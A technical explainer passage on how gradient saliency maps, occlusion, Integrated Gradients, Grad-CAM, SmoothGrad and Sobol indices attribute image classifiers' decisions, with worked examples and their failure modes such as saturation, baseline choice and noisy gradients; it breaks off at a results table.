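# Saliency maps and Sobol sensitivity indices as explanations of neural network decisions: how they work and where they fail

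## What an importance score for an image region is meant to say

A saliency map marks which parts of an image mattered most to a neural network's decision about that image. Researchers use these maps to check, for example, whether a network that finds cancer in a scan responds to the tumour or to something else in the frame. Gradient saliency, one of the oldest methods, measures how steeply the network's output changes as each pixel changes. Sobol indices come from sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's inputs drive the variation in its output. To apply them to an image, a program hides random parts of it many times and calculates how much of the resulting variation in the network's output each region causes. Both methods produce a map with one importance score per pixel or region, but the scores measure different things.

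### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, the brightness of every pixel in each colour, and returns one number for each class of object. The network in Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) took an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers, and returned a probability for each of 1,000 classes.

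One step before the end, such a network holds a raw score for each class, the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The last step, softmax, turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

A "class score" can be either a logit or a probability, and which one a heatmap explains can matter a good deal. Suppose a network classifies photographs only as dog or cat, and gives one photograph a logit of 5 for dog and 3 for cat, so that the probability of dog is 0.88. If covering a patch lowers both logits by 2, the dog logit drops to 3 but the probability stays at 0.88, so the patch matters only if the heatmap explains the logit. In their July 2026 survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey therefore ask researchers to state which score they explained.

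Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), defines an attribution method as a function that takes a network and an image and returns one number for each feature of the image. The numbers have no upper or lower limit. A feature may be a single pixel, a square of pixels or an irregular patch of similar colour. The numbers form a heatmap when they are drawn as colours over the image.

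The definition doesn't specify what the scores should be, which is the hard part. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that there is one prediction to explain but an unknown score for every feature, so infinitely many sets of scores would fit, and "importance" has no rigorous mathematical meaning that would single one out. Fel also sees this as the central difficulty. Each method therefore has to use its own definition of importance.

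Methods also differ in the access they need. White-box methods need the network's gradients or the contents of its inner layers, while black-box methods need only the outputs and so work on any classifier that a person can query. Gradient saliency is a white-box method and needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network. The Sobol method is black-box, but it has to run the network on many altered copies of the image.

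### Slope, removal and variation

Someone who sees a bright region on a heatmap may conclude that very small changes to its pixels would change the class score sharply. Gradient saliency measures this slope. The viewer may instead conclude that the score would fall if the region were removed, or that the region accounts for much of the variation in the score when the whole image varies. Sobol indices measure that share of the variation.

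The three can disagree even for a function with no neural network in it. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use a formula that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments:

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

The person has put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second, so the formula predicts $115,000. An extra dollar is worth far more in the second investment, yet most of the predicted capital comes from the first. Ancona and colleagues consider only the slope and the effect of removing an input. The shares of variation in the table follow from the same formula if the two amounts vary independently and evenly over the stated range.

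| Quantity | First investment | Second investment |
|---|---|---|
| Slope: gain from one extra dollar | 1.05 | 10 |
| Removal: capital lost without the investment | 105,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of variation, amounts between zero and their present value | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| Share of variation, amounts within 500 dollars of their present value | 1.1% | 98.9% |

All four rows are correct. Someone deciding where to put the next dollar needs the slope, while someone asking where the 115,000 dollars came from needs the effect of removal. The two bottom rows show that a share of variation depends on how far the inputs may vary. The investments rank in the same order as under removal when the range is wide, and in the same order as under the slope when it is narrow.

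In a formula this simple, each input acts alone. Image regions often interact, and then removing a region and varying it can also give different measures of its importance. Suppose a score is $a + b - ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are the visibility of two regions, from 0 for hidden to 1 for fully visible. Either region is enough for the full score of 1, just as a cat's face or its tail might each be enough to identify it. When both are visible, hiding one leaves the score at 1, so the effect of removal is zero for both regions. The slope with respect to $a$ is $1 - b$, which is also zero when both are visible, and the same holds for $b$. But if both vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, each region causes three sevenths of the variance on its own, and their interaction causes the remaining seventh.

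The words "local" and "global" can be confusing here because each has two meanings. In one sense, local importance concerns a single prediction, such as the label on a particular photograph, while global importance concerns a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. SAGE, which Sarpong and Commey treat as peripheral in their survey, is global in this sense because it measures how much a model's overall predictive performance depends on each feature. Gradient saliency maps and Sobol heatmaps are both local. Sobol indices nevertheless belong to a field called global sensitivity analysis, where "global" means that the analysis varies the inputs widely rather than slightly around one point. Ancona and colleagues similarly call a slope a local attribution and an effect measured against a baseline a global one, although both describe a single input.

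### Baselines, masks and occlusion

A network of this kind accepts only complete images, so nobody can simply take a region away. Something has to stand in for it. That stand-in is the baseline, and common choices are black, grey, the average of the training images or a blurred copy of the photograph itself. A mask then records how much of each region to keep. If $x$ is the image, $b$ the baseline and $m$ the mask, the masked image is

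$$m \cdot x + (1 - m) \cdot b$$

with the multiplication done region by region. A mask value of 1 leaves a region untouched, 0 replaces it with the baseline, and 0.5 gives an even blend.

The choice of baseline, the input used for comparison, can decide the result. Covering a black cat with a black square changes little, even if the network depends heavily on the cat. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with the function $x_1 x_2$ when both inputs equal 1. They divide the increase in the function's value from the baseline to the input between the two features. If the baseline sets both features to 0, each gets half the credit. If the baseline is 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second, the second gets all the credit.

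Occlusion is the simplest method built on removal, and Zeiler and Fergus introduced it for networks of this type. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The importance of a patch is the score of the full image minus the score with that patch covered:

$$\text{importance of patch } p = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } p \text{ replaced by the baseline})$$

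Zeiler and Fergus wanted to find out whether the network was identifying the object itself or only using its surroundings. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell steeply when the square hid the dog's face, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel, although the strongest response in a late layer of the network was to the lettering on the bodywork. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network does locate objects, but they showed only three photographs, which illustrate the conclusion without measuring how often it holds.

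The size of the square is another choice. *Grad-CAM* (2016), a paper on a different heatmap method, tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide for comparison and settled on 35 as a compromise between sharp and smooth maps. Ancona and colleagues found that in their example the map centred on the main subject only when the patches were large. The size of the square and the distance it moves each time also determine how many times the network must run. A grid of 32-pixel squares divides a 224-pixel image into 49 patches, which takes 50 runs, including one on the intact image. Moving a 35-pixel square one pixel at a time takes more than 36,000 runs.

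Covering a region can also raise a class score. In the maps in *Grad-CAM*, red marks the places where this happened and blue marks evidence for the class. The red places may contain something that resembles a rival class. Ancona and colleagues reverse these colours, and this difference alone makes a heatmap without a legend hard to read.

Occlusion has two weaknesses that matter for later comparisons. First, a photograph with a grey square in it is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the images the network learned from. The score may drop because the square hides evidence or because the picture now looks strange, and Wang and colleagues note that these two causes are hard to separate. Second, occlusion tests one patch at a time with everything else in place, so it misses evidence that appears twice, as with the cat's face and tail. This matters for the question Zeiler and Fergus asked, because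 grass or snow usually fills much of a picture and a small square covers only a little of it. A network could depend heavily on the background and still show almost no response at any single position.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Wang and colleagues recall a well-known classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. If a heatmap for one of its "wolf" decisions highlighted the animal's head, it would look right, because a person would look there, but it would be wrong about what the network used. A correct map would highlight the snow, even though that would look like a mistake.

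An attribution is plausible to the degree that it looks right to a person, and faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model's output depends on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) did much to popularise this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper about language models whose argument also applies to images. They argue that human judgement of an explanation can measure only plausibility, since people who could tell whether it was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies and so will fail on some input, which makes it more useful to ask whether it is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input.

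*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026), a study of breast scans, gives a stricter standard for images, under which an explanation should pick out every region that substantially influences the output and no others. A heatmap that highlights a lesion fails this standard if altering the lesion barely changes the prediction. Even a heatmap that meets the standard is of no use to a doctor if it correctly shows that the model depends on something medically irrelevant.

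Researchers often score heatmaps by their overlap with an outline drawn by an expert. This measures plausibility, which can improve without clear evidence of better faithfulness, as Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) show in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. They used 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients. Earlier research had found that a model can predict the type of tumour in these scans from parts of the image outside the tumour. They trained one network in the ordinary way and another with a penalty that pushed its heatmaps to stay consistent when the image was flipped or cropped. The penalty raised the share of heatmaps whose brightest pixel lay inside the tumour from 27% to 36%. On three tests that remove or restore pixels in order of importance, the new network did better on one, the ordinary network did better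 on another, and they tied on the third. These differences were small and came from a single random seed, so they do not show that faithfulness fell, but the better overlap with the tumour was no evidence that it had risen.

### The choices behind every attribution

Sarpong and Commey conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method." They trace the differences between methods to five choices that readers cannot see in a finished heatmap.

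- The value function fixes what the score is taken to be when only some features are present.
- The reference is the baseline against which a method compares the image.
- The path is the route from baseline to image, for methods that add up slopes along the way.
- The perturbation distribution settles which altered images a method tries, and how often. For a Sobol heatmap this means the random masks.
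- The conservation rule applies to methods that pass a quantity backwards through the network layer by layer, and it dictates how each layer shares that quantity out.

On this view, two heatmaps that disagree about the same prediction may both be right, like the rows of the investment table. Such disagreement is common. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They argue that we can learn something about the model from such a disagreement only if the methods are based on the same choices.

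Plain gradient saliency fits this claim less easily because it needs no baseline, path or masks. But it still assumes that the effect of a tiny change to a pixel is what matters, and the investment example shows how much depends on that assumption. Different assumptions can explain why two methods disagree, but they cannot justify a map that stays much the same after someone replaces the network's weights with random numbers. Sarpong and Commey themselves list this fault for guided backpropagation, a modified form of gradient saliency.

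## How a gradient saliency map is computed

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) sets out the standard way to turn the gradient of a class score into a heatmap. The method takes a trained classifier, one image and a class to explain, usually the one with the highest score.

1. Run the network forward on the image and read off the logit of the chosen class.
2. Run one backward pass, which applies the chain rule layer by layer from the logit down to the pixels. Training uses the same procedure, backpropagation, to adjust the network's weights. Here the weights stay fixed, and the pass returns the derivative of the logit with respect to every number in the image.
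3. Take the absolute value of each derivative.
4. Each pixel now has three values, for red, green and blue. Keep the largest.
5. Draw the resulting grid as a picture in which brighter means larger.

If $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$ and $x_{ijk}$ is the brightness of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ in colour $k$, the saliency of that pixel is

$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_{ijk}} \right|$$

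Simonyan and colleagues averaged ten such maps per photograph, computed from cropped and mirrored copies, because their network classified photographs the same way. They used the maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet challenge, a public contest in image recognition. A bright area might cover only the most distinctive part of an object, so they extended it to neighbouring areas of similar colour. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had been trained on marked object positions. This was a good result for a network trained only on labels, but the error rate measures the maps' plausibility rather than their faithfulness.

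### The score as a straight line near the image

The derivation starts from a linear classifier, whose score is $w \cdot x + b$. There the size of each weight in $w$ directly gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network's score is not linear, but close to a particular image $x_0$ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function:

$$z_c(x) \approx z_c(x_0) + w \cdot (x - x_0), \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

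The derivatives now serve as the weights. Simonyan and colleagues also describe a large derivative as a sign that a small change to the pixel would affect the score a lot. They expected such pixels to lie on the object, but this does not follow from the derivation.

A network small enough to work by hand shows how the backward pass gets these numbers. It uses ReLU units, the commonest kind in image classifiers of that period, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The image has two grey pixels, $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, and the network has three hidden units:

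$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) = 3$$
$$h_2 = \text{ReLU}(3x_2 - x_1) = 1$$
$$h_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) = \text{ReLU}(-1) = 0$$

The second layer computes two logits:

$$z_{\text{dog}} = 2h_1 - h_2 + 3h_3 = 5, \qquad z_{\text{cat}} = h_1 = 3$$

The backward pass for "dog" begins with the derivatives of the logit with respect to the hidden units, which are 2, −1 and 3. The third unit is off, and a tiny change to the pixels would not switch it on, so its ReLU replaces the 3 with 0. Multiplying what remains by the first-layer weights gives

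$$\frac{\partial z_{\text{dog}}}{\partial x_1} = 2 \cdot 1 + (-1)(-1) = 3, \qquad \frac{\partial z_{\text{dog}}}{\partial x_2} = 2 \cdot 1 + (-1) \cdot 3 = -1$$

The saliency map is therefore 3 for the first pixel and 1 for the second. Raising the first pixel from 2 to 2.1 raises the logit by exactly 0.3. The linear approximation stays exact until a unit switches on or off. Here, the second unit switches off when the first pixel passes 3, and the slope drops to 2.

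### Differentiating the probability instead

Softmax makes every probability depend on every logit. The formula that Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive for the slope of a probability can be rearranged as

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k \left( \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x} \right)$$

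So a pixel affects the probability only if it changes the chosen class's logit differently from the other classes' logits, and the most probable of those classes count most. In the small network, the cat logit has a slope of 1 for both pixels. Subtracting this from the dog logit's slopes leaves 2 and −2, and multiplying by 0.88 × 0.12 gives about 0.21 and −0.21. The two pixels are therefore equally important for the probability, although the first was three times as important as the second for the logit.

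A term added equally to every logit cancels out of this formula. Lerma and Lucas point out that two networks can therefore return identical probabilities for every image but have very different logit maps. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on a real classifier by adding the same term to every logit, which made them all depend strongly on one corner of a late layer. The change badly distorted the heatmaps computed from logits but did not affect those computed from probabilities.

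Probabilities also have a drawback, because their slopes shrink towards zero as the network approaches certainty. Simonyan and colleagues chose logits for a different reason, which they gave for a related technique that generates a typical image of a class. A probability can rise merely because other classes' scores fall, and they wanted the image to show only the class in question.

### What the absolute value discards

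In the small network, brightening the second pixel lowers the dog logit, but the saliency map shows only the absolute value, 1. The lost sign describes the effect of a change in brightness, not whether the object counts for or against the class. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, give the example of a ball. A white ball on a dark background would have a positive gradient and a dark ball on a bright background a negative one, though both are equally good evidence for "ball". They found that absolute values gave clearer maps for ordinary photographs. Signs are more useful for handwritten digits that are always white on black, where a positive gradient indicates evidence for the class.

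Keeping only the largest of a pixel's three colour values loses more information. A pixel with derivatives of 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5 looks the same on the map as one with 0.5, 0 and 0, although the score responds to all three colours in the first pixel and only one in the second.

How a map is displayed also affects what a viewer sees. A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest, and Smilkov and colleagues found that maps could appear almost entirely black unless they capped values at the 99th percentile. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) rescaled each map to a fixed range and drew it both as absolute values and in two colours that show the sign. Because of the rescaling, equally bright spots on two maps may represent gradients of different sizes.

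### Multiplying by the input and adding up slopes

Gradient times input multiplies each signed derivative by the value of the pixel:

$$x_i \, \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) explains this quantity as a linear estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero, rather than a slope. For the two investments in the previous section it gives 105,000 and 10,000, which are the exact effects of removing each one, because the investment formula is linear. In the small network it gives 6 and −1, which add up to the dog logit of 5, but neither value accurately estimates the effect of removing that pixel alone. By the linear estimate, setting the second pixel to zero should raise the logit from 5 to 6, but the logit falls to 4 because the second hidden unit switches off before the pixel reaches zero.

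Multiplying the gradient by the input also makes maps look sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of the sharpness may come from edges in the photograph itself. If black is stored as zero, the product is zero at every black pixel, so a black ball is never highlighted, however much the network depends on it.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced Integrated Gradients, which follows the slope all the way from a baseline $x'$ to the image $x$:

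$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 g_i(\alpha) \, d\alpha$$

Here $g_i(\alpha)$ is the slope of the class score $f$ with respect to pixel $i$ at the blended image $\alpha x + (1 - \alpha) x'$. The blend is the baseline when $\alpha$ is 0 and the full image when $\alpha$ is 1. With a black baseline, the images along this path are the photograph at increasing brightness. Using the whole path is meant to credit features whose slope has dropped to near zero by the time the path reaches the full image. In the earlier example where a cat's face or its tail was enough for the full score, both slopes were zero, but Integrated Gradients assigns one half to each.

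The attributions always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, so they divide the difference in score among the pixels. This property is called completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the true difference, and they advise checking this each time. Gradient times input is the one-point version with a baseline of zero, as Sarpong and Commey note. The two methods agree exactly in the small network because, without constant terms, the same hidden units stay on along the whole path.

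Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that Integrated Gradients was the only method of its type with certain desirable properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later researchers found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and it proves four results to replace them. Each result holds only within a stated class of methods, and none removes the need to choose a baseline.

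### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image, computes a gradient map, repeats this $n$ times and averages the results:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} M(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $M$ is the map for a single copy and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. Smilkov and colleagues proposed averaging the maps of noisy copies because slopes can fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person. They got the best-looking maps with noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. They judged the maps by eye because there was no correct map to compare them with.

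This variant still measures a slope, but a smoothed one. Sarpong and Commey show that the average of signed gradients is the exact gradient of a smoothed network, whose score is averaged over noisy copies of the image. This no longer holds if the program takes absolute values before averaging. A pixel whose slope is +1 in half the copies and −1 in the other half then gets a value of 1 instead of 0. The same averaging also works with other methods, including Integrated Gradients, where it smooths whatever quantity the method computes.

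### Changing the rule at each ReLU

DeconvNet and guided backpropagation pass a signal backwards through the network, much as computing the gradient does, but they treat ReLU units differently. Zeiler and Fergus built DeconvNet to show which patterns in an image activate a unit in the middle of a network. Simonyan and colleagues then showed that, apart from the ReLU step, it is equivalent to computing a gradient. DeconvNet relies on positions recorded in max-pooling layers, which keep only the strongest response in each neighbourhood. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) used a network without these layers, and DeconvNet gave poor images on it. They combined DeconvNet's ReLU rule with the gradient's and called the result guided backpropagation.

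The table shows each rule applied to the small network, where the three hidden units receive signals of 2, −1 and 3 and the third unit is off.

| Method | What passes back through a ReLU | Signals that remain | Scores of the two pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any signal, if the unit was on | 2, −1, 0 | 3, −1 |
| DeconvNet | Positive signals, even if the unit was off | 2, 0, 3 | −1, 5 |
| Guided backpropagation | Positive signals, if the unit was on | 2, 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

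The three rules give different answers about which pixel matters more. Only the rule in the first row gives the slope of the score, and Springenberg and colleagues state that the other two do not compute a true gradient. Guided backpropagation gives the second pixel a value of 2 even though brightening it lowers the dog logit, because the rule drops the hidden unit responsible for that decrease. Wang and colleagues identify this inability to show negative influence as a clear drawback of both non-gradient rules.

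Both rules also depend on the network's internal structure. A network with the single hidden unit $\text{ReLU}(3x_1 - x_2)$ returns the same dog logit as the previous network for this image and all very similar ones, but on it all three rules give 3 and −1. Guided backpropagation produces sharp pictures, but Adebayo and colleagues found that they hardly changed when the network's weights were replaced with random ones.

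### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, well before it reaches the pixels. This layer holds a stack of coarse grids, or channels, each recording how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position in the image. If $A^k$ is channel $k$ and $Z$ is the number of positions, the method averages the slope of the logit over each grid to get one weight per channel, then adds up the weighted grids:

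$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{map} = \text{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha_k A^k \right)$$

The final ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the program enlarges the coarse map to the size of the image. The map's values show where the patterns that favour the class appear, at the resolution of the inner layer, and are no longer slopes with respect to pixels. Averaging the slopes over each grid discards where in the grid they were steep, and Sarpong and Commey report that this can make the map misrepresent the prediction.

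The choice between logit and probability also matters for Grad-CAM. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that, before the final ReLU, a Grad-CAM map for a probability is a weighted sum of differences between the chosen class's logit map and those of the other classes, which is the same form as the formula for pixel slopes above. The paper argues for using probabilities because a logit map can also highlight regions that belong to other classes.

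Researchers disagree about which methods work better with probabilities and which with logits. Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities, especially for Integrated Gradients, but suggest logits for Grad-CAM because the gradients of the probabilities can vanish when the network is nearly certain. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found the reverse on three datasets: Grad-CAM-type methods did better with probabilities and methods that integrate gradients did better with logits, while results for plain gradients varied. Lerma and Lucas argue mainly from the mathematics, so the benchmark is better evidence of performance, though only by its own measures.

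### What each map costs

In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) timed several explanation methods on ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. One was RISE, a black-box method that averages thousands of random masks, giving more weight to those that leave the class score high.

| Method | Seconds per image | Main computation |
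|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.015 | One backward pass to the last convolutional layer |
| DeconvNet | 0.029 | One modified backward pass |
| Gradient saliency | 0.031 | One backward pass |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.051 | One modified backward pass |
| Sobol | 6.381 | 3,936 forward passes |
| RISE | 13.19 | 8,000 forward passes |

A Sobol heatmap took about 200 times as long as a plain saliency map, and a RISE heatmap about 400 times as long. The times are averages over 100 runs on an Nvidia Tesla P100, a 2016 graphics processor, with images processed in batches of 64. Fel and colleagues note that larger batches would reduce the times.

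Methods that use gradients are not always fast. Extremal Perturbation, a white-box method that repeatedly adjusts a mask to find the best one, took 26.48 seconds in the same comparison. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients fall between a plain saliency map and Extremal Perturbation in speed. SmoothGrad needs a backward pass for each noisy copy of the input, so using 50 copies takes about 50 times the computation of a plain saliency map. Integrated Gradients needs a backward pass for each point on its path.

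## Why a correct gradient can misstate importance

Backpropagation computes the exact derivative of a class score, apart from rounding, but a saliency map can still mislead someone who takes it to show what the decision depends on.

### Saturation

Suppose a score depends on a single input $x$:

$$f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$$

At $x = 1$ the score is 0.993, and at $x = 0$ it is zero, so the input accounts for the whole score. But the slope, $5e^{-5x}$, is only 0.034 at $x = 1$. The score has saturated, meaning that it has levelled off and a small change to the input no longer makes much difference.

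A low slope does no harm if every pixel's slope is low by the same factor, because programs usually rescale a map before drawing it. The ranking goes wrong when some inputs saturate and others don't. Add a second input with a weak but steady effect:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - e^{-5x_1} + 0.05\,x_2$$

When both inputs equal 1, the slopes are 0.034 for the first and 0.05 for the second, so a saliency map ranks the second input higher. Yet setting the first input to zero would lower the score by 0.993, compared with 0.05 for the second.

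Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the problem with the function $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which is flat beyond $x = 1$ and so has zero slope at $x = 2$. They propose an axiom called sensitivity: if an image and its baseline differ in only one feature and receive different scores, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. Plain gradients, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation all violate this axiom.

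Real classifiers saturate too. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the output of Inception V4, an ImageNet classifier, as a photograph brightens from black to normal. The output for the correct class rises while the photograph is still very dark, then flattens and barely changes near full brightness. A good classifier should behave roughly this way, since a slight change in pixel values rarely changes what a photograph shows. But as a result, the gradient may be least informative about what the score depends on when the photograph is clearest.

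### What Integrated Gradients recovers, and what it misses

Integrated Gradients adds up the slopes between a baseline and the input, so it includes the steep part of the curve. For the one-input score with a baseline of zero, it gives

$$(1 - 0)\int_0^1 5e^{-5\alpha}\,d\alpha = 1 - e^{-5} = 0.993$$

which is the full difference in score.

Half of this total comes from the first 14% of the path, so a program needs to sample enough points there. The evenly spaced sum that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend gives 0.874 with 20 points, which is 12% too low, and 0.969 with 100 points. For a photograph with a black baseline, the path starts with nearly black images. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows that the large gradients accumulate there. The attributions then mostly describe how the network responds to images far darker than the one it classified, and probably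 darker than most of its training images.

The long flat stretch can also add noise to the total, even though its slopes should contribute almost nothing. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) treats this problem as saturation within the path and concentrates on the part of the path where the class score rises.

Integrated Gradients has a blind spot of its own. Its formula multiplies the summed slopes by $x_i - x'_i$, the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so any pixel that equals the baseline gets zero. Suppose a score is $1 - x$ for a pixel that has to be dark, where 0 is black and 1 is white. If the pixel is black, the score is 1 and the attribution works out as

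$$(0 - x') \cdot (-1) = x'$$

The pixel therefore gets 0 with a black baseline, 0.5 with a grey one and 1 with a white one. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, the black parts of a killer whale stay dark on the map because the baseline is black. The article also describes a model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If the baseline were zero, a blood sugar reading of zero would get no importance, although such a reading would be fatal.

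A baseline stands for absence, and an absent feature should get no credit, so in one sense the method is working correctly. But a photograph has no colour that means "absent". The article compares several alternative baselines, all of which have drawbacks.

| Baseline | Why someone might choose it | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| The valid image farthest from the photograph | No pixel equals its baseline | It contains a lot of information about the photograph |
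| A blurred copy | It removes detail in a way people find natural | Pixels that resemble their neighbours get little credit |
| Random noise | It favours no single colour | Some pixels match the noise by chance |
| An average over many random baselines | Chance matches even out | Someone still has to choose the distribution |

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal. A near-zero score alone isn't enough, because an imperceptible change to a picture of a microscope can make its score for "elephant" zero. Attributions measured from that picture could include traces of the change. A black image and random noise both meet the two conditions, so the advice doesn't determine a single baseline.

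### Why gradients are noisy

Saliency maps of photographs often look speckled, with bright and dark pixels side by side on the same surface. One reason is that differentiation magnifies small, rapid fluctuations. Adding $0.01 \sin(1000x)$ to a score changes it by at most 0.01, but changes its slope by up to 10.

If we write the score as a sum of waves, taking the derivative multiplies each wave by its frequency $\omega$. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) argues that high frequencies therefore dominate the plain gradient of a ReLU network, and that methods that average over altered copies of the image suppress them.

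SmoothGrad shows how this works. Averaging over Gaussian noise of strength $\sigma$ shrinks each wave by a factor of $e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$, so after differentiation its weight is

$$\omega\, e^{-\sigma^2 \omega^2 / 2}$$

This weight is small for very slow and very fast waves and peaks at $\omega = 1/\sigma$, so the noise level determines which fluctuations the map shows. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) describes the combination as a band-pass filter and compares SmoothGrad maps of ResNet50 at noise levels of 0, 0.2 and 0.5. At some pixels, the sign of the gradient changes with the noise level. Because no single noise level is correct, the paper proposes combining information from several frequency bands.

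Depth can also make gradients erratic. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) compared a network's gradients at different inputs. In their simplest test, they used networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLU units per hidden layer, and computed the slope at 256 evenly spaced points. The slope changed gradually from point to point with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers it looked like white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated.

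Their explanation is that a gradient sums the contributions of all paths through the network on which every unit is on. If each input switches on a random half of the units in every layer, each extra layer halves the share of paths that two inputs have in common. The correlation between their gradients after $L$ layers is then

$$\frac{1}{2^L}$$

or about 1 in 17 million for 24 layers. Residual networks, or resnets, have skip connections that carry a signal past a layer unchanged. With these and batch normalization, which rescales the signals in each layer, the correlation falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$.

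These results apply to networks with random starting weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the problem to lessen during training. They were studying why deep networks are hard to train, not why heatmaps are noisy. Shattering can't fully explain the noise, because maps of trained resnets are also speckled.

### Max-pooling and the FORGrad filter

*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2024) traced much of the speckle in trained classifiers' saliency maps to the way the classifiers shrink images. The study used a Fourier transform to measure the fine detail, or high-frequency content, in attribution maps for 1,000 images. Frequency here means how quickly a map varies from pixel to pixel, not how quickly the score varies as the image changes. White-box methods produced much more high-frequency content than black-box methods such as Sobol and RISE, with Grad-CAM in between.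 The gradient itself also had excess high-frequency content.

The main source was max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Suppose a signal of 4 travels backwards through a max-pooling step that covers four positions. The position with the largest value receives all 4 and the others receive 0, whereas average pooling would give each position 1. Across a whole layer, max-pooling produces a checkerboard pattern. The zeros are correct derivatives, since a tiny change to any of the smaller values has no effect. But if one of those values was just below the maximum, a slightly larger increase would make it the new maximum and change the step's output.

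Several comparisons support this explanation:

- The high-frequency content of ResNet50's gradients jumped at each max-pooling step, and an untrained ResNet50 showed nearly the same pattern, so training was not the cause.
- Replacing max-pooling with average pooling greatly reduced it, both in ResNet50 and in VGG16, an older classifier without skip connections.
- Stride, the distance a pooling window moves each time, also contributed. In VGG16, a stride of 1 produced less high-frequency content than a stride of 2, while going from 2 to 4 made little difference.

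Muzellec and colleagues then tested whether the gradient's fine detail helps it predict the score of a slightly altered image. Removing nearly all the high frequencies from the gradient made the predictions only slightly worse, whereas shuffling the gradient or replacing it with zeros made them much worse. The fine detail does describe how the score responds to small enough changes, since the full gradient is by definition the best linear approximation there, but it added little for changes of the size they tried.

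Their remedy, FORGrad, removes every frequency above a cut-off from the gradient before a method uses it. They chose the cut-off separately for each network and method, using 1,280 ImageNet images, and tested the result on another 1,280. The table gives their faithfulness score for ResNet50, the insertion score minus the deletion score. This score is high if the class probability rises quickly when the pixels ranked most important are added to a blank image, and falls quickly when they are removed from the full image.

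| Method | Original gradient | Filtered gradient |
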